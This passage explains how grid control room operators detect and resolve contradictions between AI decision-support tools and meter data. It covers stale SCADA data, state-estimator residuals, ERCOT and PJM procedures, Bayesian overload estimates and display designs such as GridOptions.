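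An operator can judge whether the 150-megawatt gap is too big to be ordinary error by comparing it with the usual size of the errors. Suppose the tool's errors have a standard deviation of 25 megawatts, so about two-thirds of them are smaller than that, and each meter's errors have a standard deviation of 10 megawatts. If the errors are independent, their standard deviations combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The balance uses three meters, so its standard deviation is √(3 × 10²), or about 17 megawatts. The difference between the balance and the tool has a standard deviation of √(25² + 3 × 10²), or about 30 megawatts. The gap is therefore about 4.9 standard deviations.

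If the errors followed a normal distribution, a gap that large would arise by chance about once in a million comparisons. Real instruments produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so the true chance is higher. The gap still means that something is broken or out of date, and that waiting for the numbers to agree again is pointless.

The operator can tell which source has failed from the power balance, but not from the size of the gap. If the tool were right, the line's meter would have to be reading 150 megawatts too high, and the other three meters would have to be wrong by a combined 150 megawatts in the same direction. This is extremely unlikely if the meters fail independently, so the operator should believe the line meter's reading of 760 megawatts.

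### When agreement between meters is worthless

The four meters may not fail independently. Their readings usually reach the control room through one remote terminal unit and often over one data link. Suppose that link froze at 13:40, when the line was carrying 760 megawatts, and the flow has since fallen to 610. The screen still shows the 13:40 readings of 480, 430, 150 and 760, which balance, as would a set frozen at any other moment.

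The operator would therefore see a perfect balance whether the line is now carrying 610 or 760 megawatts, so the balance is not evidence of the present flow. The calculation would still give 4.9 standard deviations, which would lead a careful operator to reject a tool that was right.

Control room software can flag a value as old, out of range or replaced by hand, but these flags may miss stale data. *Stale Data Detection*, a guide to one such system, defines stale data as non-zero values that have stopped fluctuating as expected but still carry a good flag. The recent trend is a better check. The flow on a busy line changes a little with nearly every scan, so a reading of exactly 760.0 for twenty minutes is almost certainly stale. This check works badly for a reading of zero, since a line that is out of service also reads zero all day.

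The meter at the far end of the line is a better third source, because it has its own instrument transformers and its data normally leaves from another substation. If it reads 752 megawatts, the difference from the near-end reading is about what line losses would cause, and the tool is wrong. If it reads 604, the near-end data is probably frozen. When both substations send their data through the same regional link, the operator can phone someone at the far end and ask for a reading directly from the meter or relay.

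Links that look separate on a diagram can also fail together. AEMO's *Multiple incidents impacting NEM SCADA* (2024) reviews 18 failures of grid data in Australia between 2021 and 2023. In 16 of them, data was lost mainly because a backup failed, and 5 set off no alarm. In one case, planned work on a single link took down both links to AEMO. In another, two unrelated construction jobs, one in Victoria and one in Tasmania, damaged the two undersea cable routes between the states. These figures overstate how often backups fail, because incidents where the backup worked would seldom have made the list. But they show that an operator who has lost one source shouldn't assume its backup is working.

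Links that use different technologies can also share a physical path. NERC's *Lessons Learned Quick Reference Guide* describes a break that interrupted both the analogue and digital links to remote substations for eleven and a half hours. For the most critical substations, NERC's *Loss of Substation Data Circuits to SCADA* (2018) suggests entirely separate physical paths to both control centres, possibly from separate suppliers.

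Separate cables don't help if the data they carry is matched to the wrong equipment. NERC's *Loss of State Estimator due to Contradicting Information from Dual ICCP Clusters* (2020) describes a company with two groups of servers that received data from other control centres. When the state estimator received a signal that the main group was suspect, it switched to the backup. The backup's database had shifted, so its values no longer matched the right equipment. Hundreds of switches appeared to change position, and the estimator failed. Such data can be fresh and within a normal range, so the operator would need a physical check or a phone call to expose the error.

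Operators can also ask whether anyone is working on the data system, which might settle a contradiction faster than any calculation. In 7 of AEMO's 18 incidents, a control room didn't know about planned work on SCADA. In one of them, the work produced wrong readings that led to errors in dispatching power plants.

People can also create false agreement. ERCOT's *Transmission and Security Desk Operating Procedure* (2026) has a rule for meter readings that spoil the state estimator's solution. If the company that owns the meter can't fix or replace the reading within 10 minutes, it agrees on a "best assumed" value with ERCOT by phone and enters it by hand. The estimator needs a value, and this is probably the best one available. But both control rooms' screens and any AI tool that uses the data will then show the same guess, and an operator who comes on shift two hours later could mistake that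 for confirmation from three sources.

Shared equipment matters mainly when sources agree. If an AI tool and a meter use the same data link and still disagree, the link can't fully explain the disagreement. The operator should look for something that only one of them depends on, such as the tool's network model.

### What residuals can and can't reveal

The state estimator does a version of the substation check across the whole grid. PJM's *Manual 3A* (2026) describes an estimator that runs every minute, with the residuals displayed on a diagram of each substation. An operator who doubts a meter can therefore look up its residual at once.

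A residual of 20 megawatts could be normal for one meter and alarming for another, so the usual test divides each residual by its own standard deviation. *Linear State Estimation and Bad Data Detection for Power Systems (2020)* describes the procedure, in which the program compares the largest of these normalised residuals with a threshold, commonly 3. If it is above the threshold, the program removes that measurement and runs the estimate again, repeating until no residual exceeds the threshold.

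The same substation shows why the far-end meter is useful. Suppose the line is carrying 760 megawatts but its near-end meter wrongly reads 840. If the estimator has only the substation's four meter readings, they are 80 megawatts out of balance, and it adjusts each by 20. All four normalised residuals are then equal, so the test shows that a meter is wrong but not which one. The table, which ignores losses, shows the result of adding a correct far-end reading of 760.

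| Meter | Normalised residual with four meters | With the far-end meter added |
|---|---|---|
| Near end of the line (wrong) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Far end of the line | | 4.5 |
| Each of the other three | 4.0 | 2.1 |

The test now removes the near-end meter, and the remaining readings fit perfectly. The far-end meter was right but also exceeded the threshold at first, so discarding every suspicious reading at once would have removed its reading, which was the best one.

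This test assumes that measurement errors are unrelated and follow a normal distribution. Four readings frozen by the same link break the first assumption. The frozen readings have small residuals with each other, so if they outnumber the live readings nearby, the test may remove the live ones.

A wrong topology can cause the test to reject a correct reading even when every meter works. Suppose three identical parallel lines normally share the flow equally. One is open and its meter correctly reads zero, while the other two carry 750 megawatts each. The model still has all three in service, so the estimator fits a single flow to all three readings and gets 500 megawatts. The residuals are 250 megawatts for each working line and 500 for the open one, so the test removes the zero, the only reading that revealed the open line. On the next run, the other two readings fit perfectly, and the estimator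 assigns 750 megawatts to the open line.

In a real network, other meters would probably conflict with this result, because the model now has 2,250 megawatts flowing where there are only 1,500. The estimator might then remove more good readings or fail to solve, as MISO's did in 2003. *Diagnosis of Anomaly in the Dynamic State Estimator of a Power System (2018)* demonstrates the effect in a simulation of a small test grid, where a fault applied without updating the model made one measurement's residual cross the threshold although nobody had tampered with the data.

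Some wrong switch positions do not show up in the residuals. *Exploiting sparse structures and synergy designs to advance situational awareness (2024)* points out that if a generator is producing nothing, the position of its switch does not affect the rest of the grid, so no flow or voltage can reveal an error. The error does no harm until an operator counts on that generator to start.

Calhoun and Thiry (2021) ask in *Real-time Assessments* how control rooms can tell a data problem from a model problem. The pattern of residuals gives a rough answer. If one reading is far off and everything else fits once it is removed, the meter is probably bad. If several readings around one substation are off, or the rejected reading is a zero on a line that the model shows in service, a wrong switch position is more likely. The operator should then phone someone who can see the switch, or ask the engineer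 to run the model with the line out.

PJM relies on residuals partly because it has no practical alternative. Its model uses some 70,000 SCADA points, and PJM found that complete audits went out of date before staff could finish them. Before a new model goes live, PJM wants no more than 25 bad data points among about 51,000 measurements. In a model that meets this standard, a cluster of large residuals next to the disputed line is unusual enough to take seriously.

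An AI tool's estimate is normally outside this process, so the operator or a simple program has to work out separately how far the estimate is from the meter readings, as in the 4.9 calculation. An AI tool with its own network model may have no bad-data test.

### What ERCOT and PJM tell their operators to do

Control rooms have plenty of experience with failed tools. NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations* cites 521 problems with energy management systems that companies voluntarily reported between October 2013 and April 2019, or nearly eight a month. The resulting procedures mostly cover deadlines and who to call, but they also include different rules for what to do while two sources disagree. Under *Manual 03* (PJM, 2026), PJM compares its own contingency analysis with the line owner's before starting redispatch. The table compares some of PJM's rules with ERCOT's.

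| Situation | Grid operator | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| The state estimator or contingency analysis has not solved | ERCOT | Work on it with the support engineer for up to 15 minutes after the last good solution. Then notify others, and have a manual assessment done within 30 minutes of that solution. |
| SCADA doesn't match the estimate behind a predicted overload | ERCOT | Do not manage the congestion. Notify the shift supervisor and support engineer. |
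| PJM's results differ from the line owner's | PJM | Operate to the more conservative result. Try to resolve the difference within an hour, and call in support staff if it exceeds 5 percent and should last two hours. |
| Loss of data links or analysis tools leaves the state of the grid unknown | PJM | Treat it as an emergency and return to proven limits within 30 minutes. |

ERCOT's rule for a mismatch seems to be the opposite of PJM's. An ERCOT operator who finds that SCADA doesn't support a predicted overload waits, while a PJM dispatcher whose results differ from the owner's acts on the worse result. Both rules have good reasons, since redispatching for an overload that doesn't exist costs money and moves power onto other lines, possibly for no benefit, while waiting for an explanation leaves a real overload in place.

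ERCOT's check starts when contingency analysis predicts a flow close to a line's emergency rating, so it is good at stopping operators from acting on a false overload. It wouldn't help with the line at 610 or 760 megawatts if the program behind the check also had 610, because the program would predict no overload. An operator would have to start from the meter, and "SCADA doesn't match, so do nothing" would be the wrong lesson. PJM's rule handles that case better because the operator treats the flow as 760 megawatts until somebody can explain the difference.

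For manual assessments, ERCOT has a rule much closer to PJM's. Operators use the most limiting value unless ERCOT and the company concerned both find it to be wrong. This would be a good rule for AI tools too. An operator could dismiss a meter reading or a phone call that points to danger only if a second person, looking at different data, agreed that it was wrong. This wouldn't prevent every mistake, but it would stop a tired operator from dismissing an overload alone.

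Deadlines matter because troubleshooting can take a long time. In 2003, MISO took about an hour to get its state estimator working after discovering that it had stopped running. Calhoun and Thiry recommend deciding in advance when to switch to a backup assessment, such as after 10 or 15 minutes. They were presenting a joint review in which US regulators visited nine grid operators. According to FERC, the US federal energy regulator, the review found that operators were ready for limited failures but needed other data sources and tools for serious ones lasting more than two hours.

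A plausible wrong number from an AI tool does not by itself trigger any of the responses in the table, because the estimator has solved, the links are up, and no other company has a conflicting result. A control room therefore needs its own deadline for checking contradictions that involve an AI tool. If redispatch takes 20 minutes and the limit allows 30, a deadline of five minutes is about right, since it leaves the supervisor five minutes to decide.

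Good phone habits also help. ERCOT requires three-part communication for operating instructions. The operator gives the instruction, the other person repeats it, and the operator confirms that the repetition is correct. This catches misheard words, but not a caller who has the wrong name for a line, like the tree crew in 2003. So callers who report a problem should also describe where they are and what they can see.

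### How likely is the overload?

A tool may show the grid as secure while another program or a caller indicates an overload. Many contradictions are like this, with no two measurements of the same flow to compare. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the overload is real, based on how common overloads are and how often each source is wrong.

Suppose the line is overloaded in 2 percent of the comparisons an operator makes between the AI tool and the other source. Whether or not there is an overload, the tool is wrong 1 percent of the time and the other source 5 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of a million comparisons, 20,000 involve a real overload. The tool misses 200 of these, and the other source catches 95 percent of those 200, so in 190 cases the tool shows "secure" and the other source shows "overload". Among the 980,000 comparisons without an overload, the same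 disagreement occurs 980,000 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 48,510 times. When the sources disagree in this way, the chance that the overload is real is therefore 190 / (190 + 48,510), or 0.39 percent.

The tool is almost certainly right in this case, and an operator who believes it is not over-relying on it.

Now suppose conditions are unfamiliar, perhaps because of a severe holiday cold snap or an unusual combination of outages, and the tool misses half of all overloads but still rarely raises a false alarm. The 190 cases become 20,000 × 0.5 × 0.95 = 9,500, and the chance of an overload is 9,500 / (9,500 + 48,510), or 16.4 percent. An overload is now 42 times as likely as before, although the screen looks the same.

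| AI tool shows | Other source shows | Chance of overload, familiar conditions | Chance of overload, unfamiliar conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure | Secure | 0.001% | 0.05% |
| Secure | Overload | 0.39% | 16.4% |
| Overload | Secure | 9.6% | 5.1% |
| Overload | Overload | 97.5% | 95.1% |

How often the tool is wrong in a disagreement depends heavily on what it shows. In familiar conditions, it is wrong in about 16 percent of all disagreements, but that figure alone can mislead because nearly all of these errors are false alarms. The tool is wrong about 90 percent of the time when it alone shows an overload, but less than half a percent of the time when it alone shows "secure".

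Average accuracy hides the effect of unfamiliar conditions in much the same way. If such conditions occur 1 percent of the time, the tool's average miss rate is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 50, or about 1.5 percent, which still looks excellent. Putting that average into Bayes' rule gives a 0.58 percent chance of overload. Because the average mixes both kinds of day, this estimate is somewhat too high on an ordinary day and far too low on an unfamiliar one.

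Even a 10 percent chance that conditions are unfamiliar puts the tool's expected miss rate at 5.9 percent and raises the chance of an overload from 0.39 to 2.3 percent. An operator therefore doesn't need to be sure that conditions are unfamiliar before taking that possibility into account. Software may be able to warn automatically of unfamiliar conditions. Without a warning, the crew has to judge from the weather, the calendar and the list of outages.

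The other figures may also change on an unusual day. If overloads occur 5 percent of the time instead of 2, the chance of overload in the unfamiliar case rises from 16 to 34 percent. But storms damage meters and confuse callers, which lowers the estimate. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, and the errors of two programs that use the same network model are not.

Operators shouldn't have to do this arithmetic while a line is overloaded. Engineers can do it beforehand from logged disagreements and turn the results into a short rule for each tool. One reason to log even the disagreements that led to no problem is that engineers can't otherwise tell how often either source raises a false alarm.

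### When acting is worth the cost

Even a small chance of overload can justify action. A simple rule is to act when the probability of a loss, multiplied by its size, exceeds the cost of acting. If a redispatch costs $50,000 and would avert a loss of $50 million, it is worthwhile whenever the chance of that loss is above 50,000 / 50,000,000, or 0.1 percent.

At 0.39 percent, the expected loss is about $195,000, nearly four times the cost of the redispatch. So the operator should act on the other source even though the AI tool is almost certainly right, just as people buy fire insurance without expecting a fire. The operator doesn't have to decide which source to believe before starting the redispatch. In unfamiliar conditions, the expected loss is about $8.2 million, which makes redispatch an easy choice.

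The rule also applies when nothing contradicts the tool. In familiar conditions, a "secure" result from the tool alone leaves a 0.02 percent chance of overload, or an expected loss of about $10,000, so the operator can reasonably do nothing. In unfamiliar conditions, the same result leaves a 1 percent chance, or an expected loss of about $510,000, so the operator should find a second source or pay for the redispatch. If an independent second source also shows "secure", the expected loss falls to about $27,000, which is low enough to leave the grid alone.

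These results depend heavily on the $50 million loss figure. Most overloads don't end in disaster, because the line survives, another operator notices or a relay limits the damage. If only one untreated overload in 100 led to a $50 million loss, the average loss would be $500,000 and the threshold would be 10 percent. The operator should then act at 16.4 percent but not at 0.39 percent. A control room should set its threshold using the average loss from an untreated overload, not the worst possible loss.

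### Where the cost rule breaks down

A crew that redispatches when the chance of a real overload is 0.39 percent will do so unnecessarily about 255 times out of 256. If it compares the two sources 20 times a week, it will see this disagreement about once a week and spend about $2.5 million a year on redispatch, while a real overload will occur about once every five years. On cost alone, that spending is worthwhile if each overload would cost $50 million, but few people would keep taking the signal seriously after so many unnecessary redispatches.

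Andersen, Jefferson and Fallon (2021) warn in *Human Factors, Human-Machine Teaming, and the Cognitive Science of Real-Time Operations* that operators who trust a system too little may ignore true alarms. They also list false and nuisance alarms among the obstacles to new control room tools. The $50,000 in the rule doesn't include the harm from this loss of trust. If operators always had to act on whichever source reports the worse condition, they could eventually stop responding to both.

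A third source mostly solves this problem. Suppose the operator phones someone who is also wrong 5 percent of the time, independently of the other sources. If that person reports no overload, the chance of an overload falls from 0.39 to 0.02 percent, and the operator doesn't need to act. If they confirm the overload, the chance rises to 6.9 percent, and the operator should act. Useless redispatches fall from about 50 a year to fewer than 3, but the operator misses one real overload in 20. In unfamiliar conditions, one reassuring call isn't enough, because it leaves a chance of about 1 percent, which is ten times the threshold.

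Sometimes neither of two contradictory results is safer to assume. Suppose two lines feed a city, and the AI tool shows the western one overloaded while the meters show the eastern one overloaded. Moving power from west to east would relieve the western line but add load to the eastern one. PJM's rule of following the more conservative result doesn't help, since each result is conservative about a different line. The operator could look for an action that relieves both lines, such as raising the output of a plant inside the city. If this cost $200,000 and prevented a $50 million loss, it would be worthwhile whenever the probability of that loss was above 0.4 percent. If no such action exists, the operator should compare the expected losses from acting on each result and make changes in small steps.

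Small steps also test whether the meter is frozen. If lowering a plant's output by 20 megawatts should take 10 megawatts off the eastern line, a working meter will soon show the drop.

The operator may also run out of time before finishing the checks. In the earlier example, the line may be carrying 610 or 760 megawatts, and bringing it down from 760 to 700 means removing 60. If each megawatt moved from one plant to another takes half a megawatt off the line, the operator has to move 120, which takes 12 minutes at 10 megawatts a minute. Assuming the line can bear 760 megawatts for 15 minutes, that leaves three minutes for checking, barely enough for one phone call.

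The operator should start the redispatch straight away and check while the plants are moving. After five minutes, the plants will have moved 50 megawatts and the meter should read about 735. If it still reads exactly 760, its data is probably frozen, which is strong new evidence in favour of the tool. Reversing the redispatch then wastes only part of the $50,000. Meanwhile, at almost no cost, the crew can hold back any planned outage or switching that would put more power on the line.

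Shedding load is faster than redispatch, but it needs much stronger evidence. If cutting off 100 megawatts for an hour costs customers $1 million, it is justified only when the chance of a $50 million loss exceeds 2 percent, a threshold 20 times as high as for the redispatch. An operator who faces a 16.4 percent chance of overload and has no time for anything else should shed load. ERCOT authorises its operators to do this without senior approval, so they don't have to spend the last few minutes seeking it.

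## Designing tools that make contradictions visible

Operators can check a contradiction only after they notice it, and software can do much to help them notice it. A screen can show several options instead of one, mark a forecast as doubtful, or display the tool's number next to the meter's. Most of the evidence for such designs comes from studies in which members of the public estimated house prices and incomes. TenneT's GridOptions is the best-documented tool of this kind in a control room, but its user study included no wrong advice.

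### How GridOptions produces its options

GridOptions relieves overloaded lines by rearranging substations. Many substations have two busbars, the heavy conductors that lines connect to, with a switch called a coupler between them. Opening the coupler and dividing the lines between the two busbars sends power along different routes. Unlike redispatch, this costs almost nothing. But the first version covers nine substations, which allow far too many combinations for anyone to try by hand.

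*GridOptions Tool*, by Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, describes how the program reduces these combinations to a list that a person can read. The evening before, the program uses the grid model and the next day's forecast to calculate the flows for every permitted arrangement, both with everything in service and after the loss of any one item. It discards arrangements that would overload something and favours those that stay usable for many hours. It then joins arrangements into plans for the whole day and scores each plan on five objectives: low flows in normal operation, low flows after a failure, few switching times, few open couplers, and small changes between consecutive arrangements.

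These objectives conflict. Suppose plan A needs no switching and leaves the worst line at 95 percent of its limit, while plan B needs four switching operations and brings the line down to 82 percent. If each operation counts as much as 2 percentage points of loading, A scores 95 and B scores 82 + 4 × 2 = 90, so B is better. At 5 points per operation, B scores 102 and A is better. GridOptions repeats its search with many random weightings to collect plans that suit different priorities. It then groups them by the substations they switch and keeps a few of the best from each group. This leaves 20 to 30 plans a day, which vary in the substations they switch as well as in their scores. TenneT's existing power-flow program recalculates them in full detail.

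For each plan and hour, a table shows operators the highest line loading with and without a failure, the number of substations to change and the number of open couplers. Yellow and red mark loadings above warning thresholds. From the table, an operator can open the detailed flows for one hour or a drawing of the switches in a substation. Fairly simple plans often reduce the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20 percent.

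GridOptions is usually called an AI tool, though this version uses search and optimisation and has no model trained on past data. Its developers class it as evaluative AI, an approach the computer scientist Tim Miller proposed in 2023. An evaluative tool gives evidence for and against each option and leaves the choice to the person. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) contrasts this with "recommend and defend", in which a system gives one answer and justifies it.

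It is harder to accept 25 plans without thinking than to accept one, but all 25 come from the same forecast and grid model. One wrong switch position in that model makes every row of the table wrong, many of them probably in the same direction. The operator sees evidence against each plan but none against the model. Viebahn and colleagues acknowledge that day-ahead data is usually flawed, and they list checking the plans against live data, with the EMS's own program, as future work. That check would probably do more to catch over-reliance than another ten plans would.

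Operators also need time to understand an unfamiliar plan thoroughly before using it, and the full search is slow, so the first deployment used the same shortlist of plans every day. The developers intended to revise it perhaps once a month, after going through new plans with the operators.

### What the user study asked

*User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of all eight users of GridOptions, who were all senior operators. Each operator used the tool in the control room, filled in a questionnaire about trust in AI, and worked through 11 small tasks. Three of them later did broader tasks while the researchers recorded what they did, then rated the tool's usability and their own workload.

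| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust in AI tools | 8 | 69 |
| Usability | 3 | 92 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

Nobody failed a task. Four operators needed no help, two had questions only about the substation drawings, and two asked for help more often. These are good results for a new tool. The last two scores probably make the tool look better than it is, though, because the researchers chose two of the three operators for their excellent results in the first round. A workload score of zero also suggests that the tasks were easy, so it is a poor predictor of how demanding the tool would be to use in a storm.

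The researchers state that they did not test situations in which the AI gave a less than ideal solution, so the study can't show whether operators catch wrong advice. Its introduction still claims that the design reduces over-reliance and under-reliance, and *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* makes the same claim in nearly the same words. The claim follows from Miller's argument, but nobody had tested it on this tool.

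The operators worked almost exactly as the designers expected, except that they sometimes skipped the last two steps. They didn't open the substation drawing or look at the exact switching actions, because they already knew them. Skipping these steps is efficient and usually harmless, but an operator looking at the drawing might notice that a switch is not in the position the plan assumes. Because a fixed shortlist makes plans familiar, operators seem to check them less.

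### Evidence for every option, tested on house prices

In *Towards the New XAI*, Le, Miller and colleagues (2024) tested evaluative AI by asking 302 people to judge whether each of 12 houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The participants didn't know that the AI model was wrong about half of the houses. One group saw the AI's answer and the evidence for it, a second saw only that evidence, and a third saw the evidence for and against all three prices.

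| Display | Agreed with the AI when it was wrong | Disagreed with the AI when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Answer with its evidence | 74% | 18% |
| Evidence without the answer | 54% | 41% |
| Evidence for and against every price | 53% | 24% |

The third group also gave the most accurate probabilities and took no longer than the others. The improvement is large, though part of it may be an artefact, because people who never saw the AI's answer could agree with it only by reaching the same answer themselves.

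Whether the third display would be better in a control room depends on how often the tool is wrong. Compared with showing the answer, it cut wrong agreement by 20.6 percentage points and raised wrong disagreement by 6.6. If the tool is wrong a fraction p of the time and both errors cost the same, the change pays off only when 20.6p is greater than 6.6(1 − p), which means when p is above 24 percent. No control room would keep a tool that bad. For a tool that is wrong once in 100 times, following bad advice has to cost about 32 times as much as rejecting good advice. That is plausible for advice to put more power on a line. It is much less plausible for an overload warning, because rejecting a correct warning is dangerous too. (People would presumably behave differently with a tool that was nearly always right, so the 32 is only a rough figure.)

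The display failed when the evidence was misleading. For one house, all the evidence for "medium" was positive and there was strong evidence against "high", so everyone chose medium, but the right answer was high. An operator looking at 25 plans calculated from a wrong grid model would be in much the same position.

Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, got a less encouraging result. Participants estimated the chance that each of four people earned more than the median income, for a bonus of up to £6. The evaluative version gave no recommendation and had two buttons, one for the evidence in favour and one for the evidence against. It did not significantly improve decisions, and people engaged only superficially with the evidence. The task differed from Le and colleagues' in several ways, so the buttons may not explain the different result. But Le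 and colleagues showed some of the evidence on the screen from the start, and designers who want operators to read something should probably show it without requiring a click. GridOptions does this by showing the loadings for every plan in its main table.

### Explanations, and answering before the tool does

Le and colleagues summarise earlier research which found that people are more likely to accept a recommendation that comes with an explanation, whether or not the recommendation is correct. Explanations therefore make a person and an AI more accurate together when the AI is right, but less accurate when it is wrong.

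The content of the explanation probably matters more than whether there is one. An account of why a plan works normally comes from the same model as the plan, so it raises the operator's confidence without adding evidence. A list of the plan's assumptions is more useful. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, one of which a crew had opened, the tool might display "Assumes lines 1, 2 and 3 in service. Line 3 last confirmed 13:02." An operator who had just taken the crew's call could reject the advice in seconds, which would be harder if the tool displayed two paragraphs of fluent reasoning about flows instead.

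Another approach, called cognitive forcing, makes people think before they see the advice. Le and colleagues describe four versions: the person has to ask for the recommendation, waits 30 seconds for it, answers before seeing it and may then revise, or gets an explanation without it. Kornowicz describes a 2021 experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which, compared with ordinary explained recommendations, showing recommendations on request or after a wait reduced over-reliance but did not improve performance. Le and colleagues also report that cognitive forcing takes more time and lowers trust, and that radiologists who gave their own reading first used AI advice less, even when the AI was more accurate than they were.

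In a control room, answering before seeing the model's answer makes most sense in forecasting, where there is time for it. Before Winter Storm Elliott, PJM's staff and dispatchers started from the models' forecast and settled on about 127,000 megawatts, some 9,000 too low. If they had first written down their own forecast from the weather and the record of January 2014, it might have been just as low. But the dispatchers could at least have seen how far apart the two forecasts were.

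A milder version could help when operators look at a reading without taking it in. Instead of ticking a box marked "meter checked", the operator would type the meter's value before accepting the advice, and the software could compare it with the tool's value. This takes a few seconds and would leave a record of what the operator read. It is only a suggestion and would need a trial, because people quickly get used to typing whatever number lets them proceed.

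### Showing doubt and spotting unfamiliar conditions

Showing a demand forecast as a range, instead of a single figure such as "127,000 megawatts", helps an operator see when to start worrying. One way to produce the range is conformal prediction, which uses the tool's own past errors. If 95 percent of them were below 4 percent, the display shows the forecast plus or minus 4 percent, which here is about 122,000 to 132,000 megawatts. Demand outside the range is a clear contradiction, and the operator doesn't have to decide on the spot how large a gap is abnormal. For tools that choose between categories, the same method gives a short list of the most likely answers. Kornowicz cites a 2024 study by Cresswell and colleagues in which such lists made people more accurate at classifying images.

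The actual peak of 136,010 would have been above that range too. A range built from ordinary days is too narrow for a very unusual one. An operator who took the upper end of this range as the worst case would have underestimated the peak by about 4,000 megawatts.

A second kind of warning covers this case by comparing today's inputs with those of the most similar day in the training data. The tool displays the warning if today differs more from that day than 99 percent of past days differed from their nearest matches. Comparing whole days can catch unusual combinations that checking each input separately would miss, such as a very cold holiday when the training data contains cold days and holidays but no cold holidays.

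That threshold gives about four warnings a year on ordinary days if the forecast runs once a day. A tool that runs every five minutes would give one or two per twelve-hour shift, though they would come in clusters because conditions hardly change in five minutes. A few false warnings are worth accepting, because in the earlier calculation, knowing that conditions were unfamiliar raised the chance of a real overload from 0.39 to 16.4 percent.

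A warning about unfamiliar inputs does not catch a wrong switch position, and may even mislead the operator. When the grid model shows an open line as in service, the tool's input looks more normal than the grid really is, so the warning stays off when the advice is worst. The operator needs independent data to catch this error.

### The tool's number beside the meter's

The most direct design displays both values and the gap between them: "Tool 610, meter 760, difference 150." No trial of this display with grid operators seems to have been published, so it has to be judged by how the errors arise. It is the only one of these designs that would reliably expose the open line, because the two working meters read 750 megawatts where the model implied 500.

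Making contradictions visible conflicts somewhat with where control rooms are heading. TenneT and several other European operators are working towards "hypervision", a single interface that gathers data and advice from many separate tools. Koster (2025), in *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making*, describes it as potentially the only interface operators will use, and one of its aims is to reduce constant cross-checking between systems. This would spare operators the work of comparing a dozen screens by hand, but cross-checking is also how they discover that two systems disagree. A single screen is safe only if it does the comparison for them and keeps the raw meter reading visible, because merging the sources into one value would hide the contradiction.

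The gap display needs a threshold, which determines how many flags a crew gets. Suppose a tool estimates the flow on 200 lines and software compares each estimate with a meter every five minutes, for a total of 200 × 144 = 28,800 comparisons in a twelve-hour shift. As in the earlier example, the standard deviation is 25 megawatts for the tool's errors and 10 for the meter's, so it is √(25² + 10²), or about 27 megawatts, for the gap between them. Suppose also that once in ten shifts, one source is badly wrong and the true gap is 150 megawatts. The figures in the table assume that errors are independent and normally distributed and that each flag takes three minutes to check.

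| Flag gaps larger than | False flags per shift | Real contradictions caught at the first comparison | Chance that a flag is real | Checking time per shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 81 MW (3 standard deviations) | 78 | 99% | 0.13% | 3.9 hours |
| 108 MW (4) | 1.8 | 94% | 4.9% | 6 minutes |
| 135 MW (5) | 0.02 | 72% | 81% | 16 seconds |

More flags are worth having only if the extra ones catch enough real contradictions. Suppose checking a flag costs $200, including the cost of delayed work, and catching a real contradiction saves $50,000 on average, allowing for the fact that most would have done no harm. Checking is then worthwhile if at least one flag in 250 is real. Lowering the threshold from 5 standard deviations to 4 adds about 1.8 flags a shift, and one in 81 of those is real, so the change is worthwhile. Lowering it again to 3 adds 76 flags a shift, of which only about one in 14,000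 is real. Checking those would waste time, and the crew would soon stop reading any flags. In this example, then, about two flags a shift are worth attention.

The right threshold depends on conditions. If a storm raises real contradictions to one per shift, a flag at 4 standard deviations has a 34 percent chance of being real. Real data is also messier than the table assumes. If brief data glitches affect one comparison in 2,000, they add 14 false flags a shift. The software can remove most of those by waiting until a gap has lasted for three comparisons, but this delays warnings of real contradictions by ten minutes, a third of the time NERC allows to correct a violation of the most important limits.

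Showing only the gaps that would change a decision, where one value is above the line's limit and the other is below, would have hidden the open line. Both 750 and 500 megawatts were below the emergency rating of 900, and the gap mattered only because of what it revealed about the third line. The filter would, however, cut the 78 flags to about 4 if one line in 20 has such a gap. A reasonable compromise would be to use the lower threshold near limits and the higher one everywhere else, and to group gaps at neighbouring meters into one flag.

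### A tool that asks for help

A tool can also alert the operator when its own confidence is low. *Learning to run a power network with trust* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition that quantified this idea. Programs ran a simulated grid for 24 separate weeks while an opponent disconnected lines at random times. A program could alert an imaginary operator, whose attention the organisers modelled as a budget. The budget allowed three alarms when full and recovered by 1.5 alarms a day. An alarm counted as useful if it came between 10 minutes and an hour before a collapse, early enough for a person to study the problem.

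The winner got through 16 of the 24 weeks and sent a useful alarm before 5 of its 8 failures. The runner-up also failed 8 times and sent useful alarms before 4. The winner averaged 0.63 alarms a day over roughly 132 simulated days, or about 83 alarms in total and 17 for each failure it predicted. Some of the other alarms may also have been sensible, because the program might have avoided a real danger. By the standard of one in 250, even one in 17 would be well worth an operator's time.

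The three missed failures, out of eight, are more worrying. In each, the program's last alarm came only ten minutes before the collapse, which was too late, and typically followed an attack on an important line. Marot and colleagues hope that such alarms will spare operators from constant supervision. But an operator who stops supervising because they expect an alarm when help is needed is taking the absence of alarms as a sign that nothing is wrong, as FirstEnergy's operators did in 2003.

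Failures may also be harder to predict in better tools. The competition's organisers tried a simple alarm rule on two programs, neither of which completed any of 24 scenarios. The rule gave a valid alarm in 14 scenarios for a program that did nothing, but in only 10 for an expert program that simulated its actions. An improved rule raised the figures to 21 and 13. A program that fixes the easy problems fails only on the difficult ones, which are hard to predict. No human operators took part, so the competition didn't test how people would respond to the alarms.

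The European research project AI4REALNET is building this idea into AINETUS, an assistant that recommends switching and redispatch to relieve congestion. The project runs until March 2027 and includes TenneT and the French operator RTE. According to Bessa's *AINETUS*, the assistant's alarm functions predict when the AI agent will fail, estimate uncertainty, and show explanations on a dashboard. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* describes a use case that alerts the operator when limited data prevents full autonomy. LF Energy, the foundation that hosts the software, lists it at the "sandbox" stage in its own *AINETUS*, with smart alarm management still to come.

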